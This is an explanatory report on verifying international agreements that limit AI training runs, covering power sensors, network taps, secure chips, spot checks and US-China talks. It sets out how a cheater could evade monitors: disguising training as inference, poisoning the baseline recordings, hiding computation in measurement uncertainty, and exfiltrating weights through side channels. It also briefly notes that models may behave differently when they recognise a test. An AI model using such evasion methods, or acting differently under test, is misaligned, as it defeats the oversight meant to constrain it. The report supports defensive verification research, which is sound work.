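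A snapshot from early in a large run looks like one from a small, permitted run, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit. Inspectors also have to check more chips to catch smaller runs, because those runs occupy fewer chips. He calculated that, for an owner with 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have to examine 60 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, but about 3,000 for the same chance of catching one of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

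Shavit estimated that catching training runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. He assumed a world chip stock equivalent to 30 million H100s. If the stock passes 50 million by the end of 2026, as Epoch's sales figures suggest, the same task would take about 390 inspectors.

Several parts of the scheme did not exist in 2023. Researchers had already fooled an earlier version of the re-running test with forged transcripts, and a government might spend more on a forgery than on the run itself. Repeating a computation never gives exactly the same weights, because hardware behaves slightly differently each time, so inspectors have to accept an approximate match, which makes forgery easier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) still lists the detection of forged code and data as an open problem.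 *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) states that trustworthy monitoring firmware, and tamper-resistant ways to read its results, do not yet exist.

Shavit also had no reliable way to tell whether a chip was training a model or, for example, simulating the climate, so he would have exempted some chips from snapshots. Researchers have since made much more progress on this problem.

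### Recognising training by its power use

In each training cycle, the chips run examples through the model, work backward through it to find how each weight should change, and then update the weights. Inference needs only the first step. The backward step takes about twice as much computation as the first, and power draw drops sharply for a moment during the update, probably because the chips are mostly moving data.

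In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) looked for this pattern in nine counters built into Nvidia chips, which report measurements such as power, temperature and memory use. They read the counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and taught a program to tell training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time. They then went through five rounds of inventing disguises for training and improving the program to catch them.

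The program was right 92.2% of the time on average against types of disguise that were new to it. Its accuracy was lowest, at 43%, when the evader had studied an earlier version of the program and scattered small weight updates through a large amount of inference.

The program also misclassified about 3% of other work as training. In a data centre with 10,000 chips running only inference, it would wrongly flag about 300 chips at any moment, or all of them if they were all running a workload that it misclassified.

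The main weakness is that the owner's software reads the counters, so a dishonest owner could replay readings from a day of permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari say that against such an owner, their method needs hardware that prevents forged readings.

A sensor outside the chip avoids this. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

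Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The program detected three of them at least 99% of the time, with no earlier examples of the disguise being tested. It detected the fourth, again a mixture of small updates and inference, only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. After Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for the dip in power, detection rose to at least 98%. They designed the rule for this disguise, so it may detect new ones less often.

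*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a program that learns only the current that one H200 draws during permitted work (inference and idling). The program raises an alarm when the current departs from that pattern. An evader therefore has to imitate a particular permitted workload, which is harder than not looking like training. In Kimpson's test, the program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

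At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Monitors could ignore alarms unless many chips triggered them together, as should happen during a large training run. Kimpson tested only one chip and a very small model, so his results don't show how well this would work.

The recordings of permitted work are the weak point. If the owner secretly trains a model while inspectors are making them, the program learns to treat training as permitted. Kimpson set the alarm level with 340 five-second windows of permitted work. Adding 18 windows of training reduced detection of one disguise to zero. The inspectors would have had no warning, because the program raised no alarms during permitted work and still detected undisguised training in tests. Inspectors would need to control the chips completely while recording, much as American scientists had to lower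 their own cable beside the Soviet device in 1988.

Monitors would prefer to install one power meter for a whole building rather than a probe on each of 100,000 chips. In a large training run, all the chips calculate and then exchange results in step, about once a second, so the power use of the whole data centre rises and falls in rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The program detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate.

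Of the eight disguises they tried, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the program. The strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the program still caught at least 87% of such runs. The daily test used a stricter alarm rule, because a 1% false alarm rate across 288 five-minute periods would produce about three false alarms on a day with no hidden training. In small experiments, a developer using this disguise needed 93 to 267% more computation to train an equally good model.

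These results are promising, but they come from simulated power data. Other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. The method is also designed to detect only training in which the chips work in sync.

### How much work power readings can hide

If there is a limit on the size of training runs, monitors may want to know how much computation took place as well as what kind. A power meter could help, because every operation uses energy, but its readings are hard to convert into a count of operations. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the voltage and even the values that the chip multiplies, all of which the owner controls.

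In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues work out how much a cheater could hide in this uncertainty. The owner declares *D* operations. Honest operations might cost anywhere from *r*_low to *r*_high in energy, and the energy for idling and other overheads is uncertain by an amount *E*. A cheater runs the declared work as cheaply as possible, pretends that it was expensive, and spends the difference on hidden operations that cost as little as *r*_hidden each:

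hidden operations ≤ [(*r*_high − *r*_low) × *D* + *E*] / *r*_hidden

Suppose the declared work takes up half of what the chips can do, each declared operation uses between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy, each hidden one uses 0.8, and the overheads are known exactly. The cheater can then hide work that takes up 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8, or 25%, of the chips' capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

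Measurements on Nvidia's A100, an older chip, put the worst case for hidden work at 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast as the declared one. A real cheater might not be able to meet all the assumptions behind this worst case at once, but Kimpson and colleagues found a way of scheduling the work that hid at least 41%. With further restrictions, such as letting inspectors re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions, the worst case fell to 5.9%.

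If these shares also held for a data centre with 100,000 H100s, hiding 41% of its capacity would allow a secret run of 10^26 FLOP in about 28 days. With 5.9% hidden, the same run would take about 196 days, which gives monitors much more time. But with a million chips, hiding 5.9% would allow the run in about 20 days.

Power readings alone are therefore much better for recognising training than for measuring how much of it took place. To verify a limit on the size of a run, monitors would have to establish what the declared work was and check it by other means.

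### Recording traffic and re-running samples

Re-running a sample of declared work shows that the work happened, but not that the chips did nothing else. A data centre could report Monday's work accurately and leave out a secret run on Tuesday. Monitors therefore need to draw the sample from a record of everything the chips did.

Network taps, which are devices that copy the data passing through a cable, could help monitors check what a declared data centre computes. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a design in which taps record the traffic to and from the AI servers. The owner keeps the full record, and the monitors receive only hashes of it. Later, the monitors choose some hashes at random, and the owner has to feed the matching data into a sealed computer system, which re-runs the work and reports only whether that work followed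 the rules.

The owner could not change a record after learning which ones the monitors had picked, because its hash would no longer match. Forged transcripts remain a problem, because the sealed system would still have to detect a false record when re-running it.

In principle, the design could use existing chips and components already on sale. Its author hopes to keep its cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's, and ideally below 1%, but has not yet tested the system in a laboratory.

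Zero-knowledge proofs might one day replace some of the re-running. They let the owner prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data. Shavit considered them far too inefficient for large models. They may also prove less than they seem to. Kimpson and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which a "hollow" model passed such a test with little computation.

Taps only work if data can't go around them. A dishonest owner might hide equipment in the servers to send signals by radio, by sound or through the power cables. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes metal enclosures around groups of servers, deliberate interference, sensors and surprise inspections.

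These defences do not have to block every signal. If hidden channels carried no more than 5,000 bits a second, copying out a model with 70 billion eight-bit weights would take more than three years. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the monitored cluster, though this is best treated as a first guess because it comes from three weeks of reading.

Monitors could also limit how fast groups of servers communicate. According to MIRI, a group of server racks that answers customers' requests needs to exchange only a few gigabits a second with the rest of the data centre. At 5 gigabits a second, sending one update to a model's 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, would take almost four minutes, while ordinary training sends an update about once a second.

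But a developer can send changes less often or compress them, and MIRI expects this to reduce the model's quality only moderately for the same amount of computation. A speed limit would therefore leave a patient cheater a way to train. It would also make permitted work less efficient for some operators, who speed up inference by splitting it between groups of servers over fast links. The limit would still help, because a cheater who communicates less needs more computation to train an equally good model.

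### Secure hardware and the people around it

Monitors could rely on a chip to report its own activity instead of watching it from outside. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a protected area inside the hardware that measures what the chip does and signs the result with a private key, as in the proposed location checks. Another feature, secure boot, would prevent the chip from starting with software the monitors had not approved.

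Parts of this technology are already on the market. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have released or announced chips with a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's data. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried using it, with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, to test a model's safety without exposing the model. Baker and colleagues think attackers could probably break the existing versions.

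A test is also easier between partners than between rivals, who would distrust each other's chips, as they would with location checks. The low-trust draft rules out trusting any chip made by the other side, even after inspection.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a way around this. A separate security processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. Each side would supply its own version, and the device would lock itself if the two versions gave different outputs. A hidden flaw in one would do little harm as long as the other worked properly. Both sides would still have to trust the case, or put one side's case inside the other's.

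Aarne and Petrie also propose that an international body watch the factories and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. If it examined one device in 1,000, it would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. That is useful against a plan to train a model on thousands of chips. But a thief who wanted to copy a model out of the system might need only one compromised device, and the sample would have a 0.1% chance of including it.

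Cameras and inspectors are needed to protect the equipment that detects what a chip is calculating, which they cannot observe themselves. In the low-trust draft, monitors continuously watch who enters the data centre, which devices visitors touch and how the taps are wired. Inspectors examine the sensors and other parts at random.

MIRI describes several levels of server inspection. An inspector can check the outside of a server while it runs, but has to shut it down to look for hidden parts inside. X-rays can reveal differences from the official design. Taking the server apart completely would reveal the most, but MIRI is not sure that even this would find everything a capable state could hide. It is therefore largely unknown how often inspectors would recognise a problem.

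### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues organise these methods into six layers, which they would apply to work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months. Monitors must check four things: that the declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that there are no hidden chips. A complete layer has to cover all four, because a cheater will look for the weakest check.

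| Layer | What monitors rely on | How ready it was in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own signed records | Some features on sale, but with severe security problems; older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Might work with existing chips; the strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar signals, combined with re-running | Might work with existing chips; needs sensors and a trusted cluster |
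| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Could start soon; results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions in what staff say | Simple and already familiar; results depend on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use; hard for others to check |

Baker and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that the three technical layers could probably be evaded until researchers had made substantial progress, and that the three layers that depend on people could offer some assurance with little preparation. The 2026 experiments have strengthened the case for physical sensors more than for any other layer, because they showed that a probe outside the owner's control can recognise training on a single chip. They help less with that layer's other task, which is adding up how much computation took place.

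The layers are also not fully independent. The technical layers all depend on the physical security of the same buildings, and a government that can silence its engineers weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of exposing a violation and they were all independent, they would miss it 1.6% of the time. If the technical layers always failed together and the human layers always failed together, but the two groups were independent of each other, they would miss it 25% of the time.

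### When a model learns from its own outputs

The sensors described above are meant to detect the backward step and the weight update. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, these steps can be a small part of the computation. The model first tries a task many times, which is ordinary inference. A program then scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

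Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem, and the developer trains it only on the best one. If writing an answer takes one unit of computation, training on it takes about three, one for the forward step and two for the backward step. Inference then accounts for 16 of the 19 units, or 84%. The developer could also produce the answers in one data centre, which it has truthfully declared as an inference site, and update the weights in another. Nothing at the first site would trigger Kimpson's alarm, because the chips there would be doing what the developer had declared.

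The same overlap weakens one of Shavit's defences against forgery. He suggested that developers record a hash of their training data before a run begins, so that they could not invent a suitable data set afterwards. But when a model learns from its own answers, those data do not exist before the run, a problem Shavit left open.

Two other checks also cannot fully distinguish training from inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers checking the number format, since people sometimes assume that training needs more precise numbers, but some developers already train large models with low precision. It also considers checking whether the weights in a chip's memory change, which it says might be feasible within three years. This could show that a chip was not updating a model, but not whether the chip's outputs would later be used to train a model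 on another chip.

A rule that restricts training but not inference therefore limits less than it appears to, unless monitors can also follow what happens to the outputs. To make this possible, the low-trust draft proposes recording the inputs and outputs of every piece of work. It argues that the total amount of computation, or the share spent on training, reveals too little about what a developer is doing. Such a record would be far more sensitive than a power reading, since it would contain customers' requests and the company's research.

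### Whether spot checks are enough

Nobody could re-run everything a large data centre does, so all these schemes rely on samples. The low-trust draft and MIRI argue that samples are enough because a cheating state has to stay hidden, and a single failure would expose it. An attacker in ordinary computer security, by contrast, can fail a thousand times and needs to succeed only once. If a secret run had a 1% chance of being discovered each day, independently of the other days, it would have a 63% chance of being discovered within 100 days.

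By this argument, a state will not cheat if the probability of being caught, multiplied by the harm it would suffer, exceeds its expected gain. Monitors can therefore add cheap, imperfect layers of monitoring until cheating is too risky.

This works best against a long run on many chips, which gives monitors many chances to detect cheating. It works much less well when a cheater needs to succeed only once, as in Aarne and Petrie's example of copying a model out through a single device. A state could also, as the draft concedes, practise in secret on a replica of the monitoring system and then use only the methods that had worked reliably. The 1% in the example might then be close to zero on every day of the run.

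A hash that does not match may be a sign of cheating, but a fault in a memory chip can also cause a mismatch. If monitors checked ten million records a day and one in a million failed because of an ordinary error, they would have ten mismatches to explain every day. A cheater could blame a malfunction, but if monitors treated every mismatch as a violation, their false accusations would soon destroy the agreement.

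Being caught may also harm a violator less than the argument assumes. Russia kept its 9M729 missile for years after the United States accused it of a violation, and the evidence remained secret. A hash mismatch inside a sealed computer would be even harder to explain to the public than a missile test.

The low-trust draft proposes that the parties test the system together before relying on it, to learn which errors are normal and what causes them. They would also agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, disclosing more at each step until they could attribute it to a fault or to cheating. Spot checks are much more convincing with such a procedure, but the parties would have to decide beforehand how much of a secret model they would reveal to clear themselves.

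## A US-Chinese agreement on training runs: access, secrecy and timing

The United States and China hold about four-fifths of the AI computing power sold since 2022, so an agreement on training runs would have to start with them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, examines what a fairly modest agreement would require. Mark Daley is the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada.

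### Declaring large runs in advance

In Daley's reference case, the two governments agree on a threshold for training runs, measured as total computation on the chips the agreement covers. Developers must declare any run above the threshold beforehand and accept monitoring of it. The agreement does not limit the size of declared runs.

The agreement is meant to warn each government, before training finishes, that the other is training an unusually large model. Both might want this if they expect development to continue and doubt that a small lead would last. A government that thinks its lead could become permanent gains more from secrecy, and Daley would not expect it to join. He assumes that the two sides share an interest in warning and does not try to prove it.

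National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and owners of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A technical secretariat run by both governments would receive some of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If the secretariat found a discrepancy, it could request managed access, a visit under conditions that protect the host's secrets. The governments would agree in advance on what counted as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. They would also need help from other countries that host AI chips.

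Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP, and a company declares a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 200,000 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, the chips need about 43 days to finish it. If they stay equally busy for 60 days in total, they can do another 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for a second, undeclared run above the limit. The company might say that it had to repeat work after a breakdown. To check this, monitors would need some information about what the chips were computing.

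### What else the monitors would learn

Each piece of evidence about compliance also contains information the other side wants for other reasons. Daley gives most of the items below as lists, so the pairing is approximate.

| What monitors need to know | Who would have to reveal it | What else they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips there are, of what type and where | Chip makers, cloud providers, cluster owners | How much computing the country could mobilise, and how fast |
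| How the chips are connected | Cluster owners | Where the bottlenecks are |
| How busy the chips are | Cluster owners, cloud providers | How reliable the country's computing is, and which sites do military or intelligence work |
| When a run will start and how large it will be | AI companies | How often a company experiments and when its next model is due |
| What the chips compute and send to each other | AI companies, cluster owners | How a company organises its most valuable work |

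Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose research Daley summarises, use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when a state cannot see enough with its own satellites and spies, and when permitted and forbidden activities share a building. An AI data centre can host both permitted and forbidden training runs, and although satellites can find a large one, they cannot show what it is computing.

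The argument comes down to a comparison of two amounts of access. Let *a*_min be the least access that gives the monitoring state the confidence it demands, and *a*_max the most that the inspected state will grant before exposure costs it more than the agreement is worth. They can agree only if

*a*_min ≤ *a*_max

In the 1963 dispute over nuclear test inspections, *a*_min was seven a year and *a*_max was three.

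Better technology should lower *a*_min, because satellites and automated analysis let monitors learn more without going inside. Daley accepts this but thinks *a*_max falls too, because the same software can draw more conclusions from each record the host hands over. Monitors may also keep the records for years, so the host has to consider what future AI systems could infer from them. If new software cuts the access monitors need from six units to four, but cuts the access the host will accept from seven to three, an agreement that was possible becomes impossible.

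Daley describes a loop that makes this worse. Fear of spying leads the host to release less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and increases the host's fear. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification for the domestic part of the loop. In that history, politicians sometimes used real technical uncertainty, such as the possibility of muffling a test in a cavity, to reject any agreement.

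It is unclear how strong this loop would be, because the two countries already spy on each other's computing. Only the information that an agreement adds to what they already know should count against it. An agreement would probably reveal less new information about the United States, where researchers already estimate the power of many large data centres from permits and satellite images. China publishes less, so the same declaration might reveal more about its computing.

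### Separating the answer from the secret

Daley's remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system should give the other side only the answer to a question about compliance. The inspected party should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on, rather than having to rely on a promise by inspectors to ignore what they happen to see.

Verifying a limit on training runs without exposing company secrets is hard, even if monitors receive only yes-or-no answers. Suppose a sealed computer examines a company's records and tells the monitors only whether a run was below the limit. One answer reveals very little, but if monitors can ask about any size they like, ten answers are enough to place the run in one of 1,024 size ranges. If the computer reports every day whether a large run is under way, a year of reports reveals when each of the company's major projects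 started and ended. Monthly reports would reveal less, but a 29-day run could begin and end between two of them.

Daley therefore wants the secretariat to test how much its channels leak when monitors ask repeated questions and combine the answers with other data, and to limit how long it keeps the answers. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says this does not show that a whole agreement could protect its secrets against a hostile state. Whether monitors of frontier training can achieve that "remains conjecture". No rule in the agreement can limit what intelligence agencies work out from other sources.

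An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, is more hopeful. It argues that human inspectors notice and remember things they were not sent to look for, whereas programmers can write code that keeps only what the check requires and that both sides can read in full beforehand. It cites the joint test by Anthropic, OpenMined and Britain's AI Security Institute as evidence. This is a good argument for using software instead of human inspectors, but it does not settle Daley's doubt, because rivals would still distrust the hardware that runs the software.

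Daley also proposes testing claims that an agreement is easy to evade. Both governments would agree beforehand on what a cheater could plausibly do. Independent teams would then try the evasion, disclose who had paid them and report the uncertainty in their results. For sensitive methods, a panel that both sides trusted could keep the details secret and publish only the conclusions.

Scientists did something similar for the nuclear test ban. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the treaty's monitoring system. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises in each country.

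### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter agreement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. So they want to stop progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe.

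The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Owners would have to register any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a monitored facility. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, and Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to bring in or suppress developers elsewhere.

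DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both were close to the frontier in 2025, and the proposed ban would have stopped them. Daley's case has no fixed limit, and a government could set the limit high enough to cover only a few runs a year.

A lower limit greatly increases what monitors have to watch. The table assumes that H100s run at 40% of their top speed and cost about $31,000 each. The price is based on the $500,000 that Scher and colleagues give for 16 of them in 2025.

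| Limit in FLOP | H100s that reach it in 30 days | Cost of those chips | H100s that reach it in a year | Power for the year-long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 96,000 | $3 billion | 7,900 | 8 MW |
| 10^25 | 9,600 | $300 million | 790 | 0.8 MW |
| 10^24 | 960 | $30 million | 79 | 0.08 MW |

Satellites can find most sites above about 10 megawatts if nobody hides them. At a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a violation completed in 30 days would need a site of about 100 megawatts, but a cheater willing to take a year could stay just below 10. At a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the cheater would need only about one megawatt to finish in 30 days, or a few racks of servers to finish in a year. Far more organisations could also afford the chips. A hidden stock of a million H100s would be enough for about ten month-long violations at once under the higher limit and about 1,000 under the lower one.

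The draft combines supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to locate existing chips. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to chips in monitored facilities.

The limit of 16 chips enforces the ban well, because 16 H100s would need about five years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. It does much less to enforce the approval requirement for smaller runs, since the same chips could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in only 18 days.

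The draft also exposes more secrets than Daley's case does, because inspectors would monitor ordinary research as well as the largest training runs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but accept that risk because they consider the alternative worse. They think the agreement would work technically if states adopted it at once, but that states lack the political will to do so.

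### How a fixed limit loses force

A limit on computation restricts capability only indirectly, since developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year. A result that takes *C* FLOP today will then take, after *t* years,

*C* / 3^*t*

If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, a tenfold reduction takes log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years. A model that needs 10^25 FLOP today would then need 10^24, and developers could train it legally under the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. After three years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today.

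To keep the same models out of reach, the parties would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. After three years it would be 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in 67 days. Owners would not have to register a group of that size, so they could break the ban with unregistered chips.

This is one reason for the draft's restrictions on research. If they slowed the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.3-fold, a tenfold reduction would take almost nine years. But monitors would then have to watch what researchers study, write and discuss, which would mean monitoring fewer machines and many more private conversations. The threefold rate is also an assumption, and efficiency may improve faster for some skills than for others. Scher and colleagues give no fixed rate, but they expect models trained at the limit to become more capable, perhaps much more, before any agreement takes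 effect.

In Daley's case, efficiency gains would make declarations less informative, because a run too small to require declaration could produce a model the other government wanted to know about. Some models also perform better when they use more computation to answer a question, so a developer can improve a model's abilities without a new training run. Daley regards the size of a run as a useful warning sign for the near future and expects the parties to revise what they monitor.

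The threshold would be easier to lower under his agreement than under a ban. Companies would have to declare more training runs and accept more exposure, but they could continue their work. Each time a ban's threshold was lowered, it would forbid runs that were legal the year before, and either government could block the change.

### Detecting a run before it ends

Other states can respond more effectively to a secret training run while it is still going on. Once the model exists, its owner can copy it elsewhere, and no inspector could be certain of finding every copy. According to Daley, monitors who discover the run at that stage provide information but no warning.

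Suppose monitors have an independent 5% chance each day of detecting an undeclared run, and governments need 14 days to investigate and respond. Detection is then useful only if it comes at least 14 days before the run ends. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the chance of detecting it in time depends heavily on how many chips the violator uses.

| H100s | Length of run | Chance of detection before it ends | Chance of detection at least 14 days before it ends |
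|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | over 99% | over 99% |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 77% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 14% | none |

The numbers are invented, and the contrast would be less extreme in practice because a large site should be easier to find than a small one. Even so, a violator with more chips leaves other governments less time. Analysts took years to find the Krasnoyarsk radar, but they would have only days to find the largest of these clusters. Even a challenge inspection like those the Chemical Weapons Convention allows could start too late.

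Monitors could gain time by spotting the cluster during construction. The 29 days matter most if the site already exists and its owner has hidden it or declared it for some other purpose. At declared sites, power sensors might detect training within minutes, if the experimental results hold up in real data centres. Most of the delay would then come from deciding what the alarm meant and how to respond.

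Daley wants chips to produce evidence throughout a training run, and he wants a fast procedure for challenging suspicious runs. He also wants the parties to agree on graduated responses, from extra inspections to losing access to each other's markets. Stopping a run early would not fully undo a violation, because developers save copies of a model during training, and even a half-trained model may be useful.

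### Politics and the nuclear analogy

Panda and McKeon advise against designing AI verification around the worst case. No agreement could meet a standard that rules out every imaginable evasion. But governments find it hard to dismiss a disastrous possibility, and fear of a Soviet first strike influenced American planning throughout the Cold War. Panda and McKeon expect politics to remain the main obstacle, but they want technical work to begin even while a political opening looks unlikely, and they propose an exchange between verification experts.

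Scher and colleagues, by contrast, consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. They set a low limit on the size of training runs because nobody knows how large a run would have to be to produce a dangerous model. The old test of tolerating violations too small to matter still makes sense if a missed run would most likely give one country a few months' lead, but it offers little reassurance if that run could end in catastrophe. Much of the disagreement about how strict verification must be therefore depends on how much harm people think a single undetected model could do.

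Advocates of slowing AI development see verification as the way for rivals to do it. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing the development of automated AI research. Amodo argues that such tools could let the US and China slow down without relying on trust alone, and cites nuclear arms control as a precedent.

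The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, doubts that the precedent applies. NIPP (2026) calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that countries compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories, energy and skilled people. This is a serious objection to limits on AI capability as a whole, but it is weaker against Daley's case, in which governments would report one kind of industrial activity and remain free to compete.

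Daley uses the nuclear comparison only for methods of verification. Some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. Two countries that each hope to win a lasting lead in AI have no such basis for restraint. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants mechanisms that make deception harder, but finds the record of arms control inspections of limited use because models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test. That is a greater problem for rules about how models behave than for a declaration of how much computation was used to train them.

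In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advise the two governments not to seek an arms control agreement for now. They recommend a modest exchange of technical practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, with export controls off the agenda. They also want technical experts to attend alongside senior officials, citing a meeting in Geneva that stalled in 2024.

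### The dialogue since September 2026

The official talks have so far stayed close to that modest model. On 24 September 2026 China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next day, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. It expected the next exchange by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

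An incident channel could help in a crisis, but it depends on what each government chooses to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says he expects that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on when to notify each other. He thinks the channel's survival would also depend on how it protected sensitive information. So even this much smaller arrangement raises the questions of threshold and secrecy that Daley describes.

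On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The subjects he reportedly named did not include monitoring of training runs.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, according to Bessent, the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.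 Monitoring from outside would be very difficult, because a missile looks the same on radar whether an officer or a program ordered the launch.

Trump's public statements leave it unclear how much more he wants. He told Fox News that both leaders favoured AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But VOA reported that he has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

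The US and China continued to compete over chips during the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200s it could still buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply of chips. As China relies more on its own chips, outsiders will find its computing power harder to count.

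By 4 December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate November round of the dialogue or any result on verification. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points to divided responsibility within both governments as an obstacle. In the United States, no single institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models or of talks with China about their risks.

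Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to conclude an international pact on AI safety in Manchester in November 2027. He would need American and Chinese consent, according to a Politico analysis relayed by Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, and few people know what the pact would contain.
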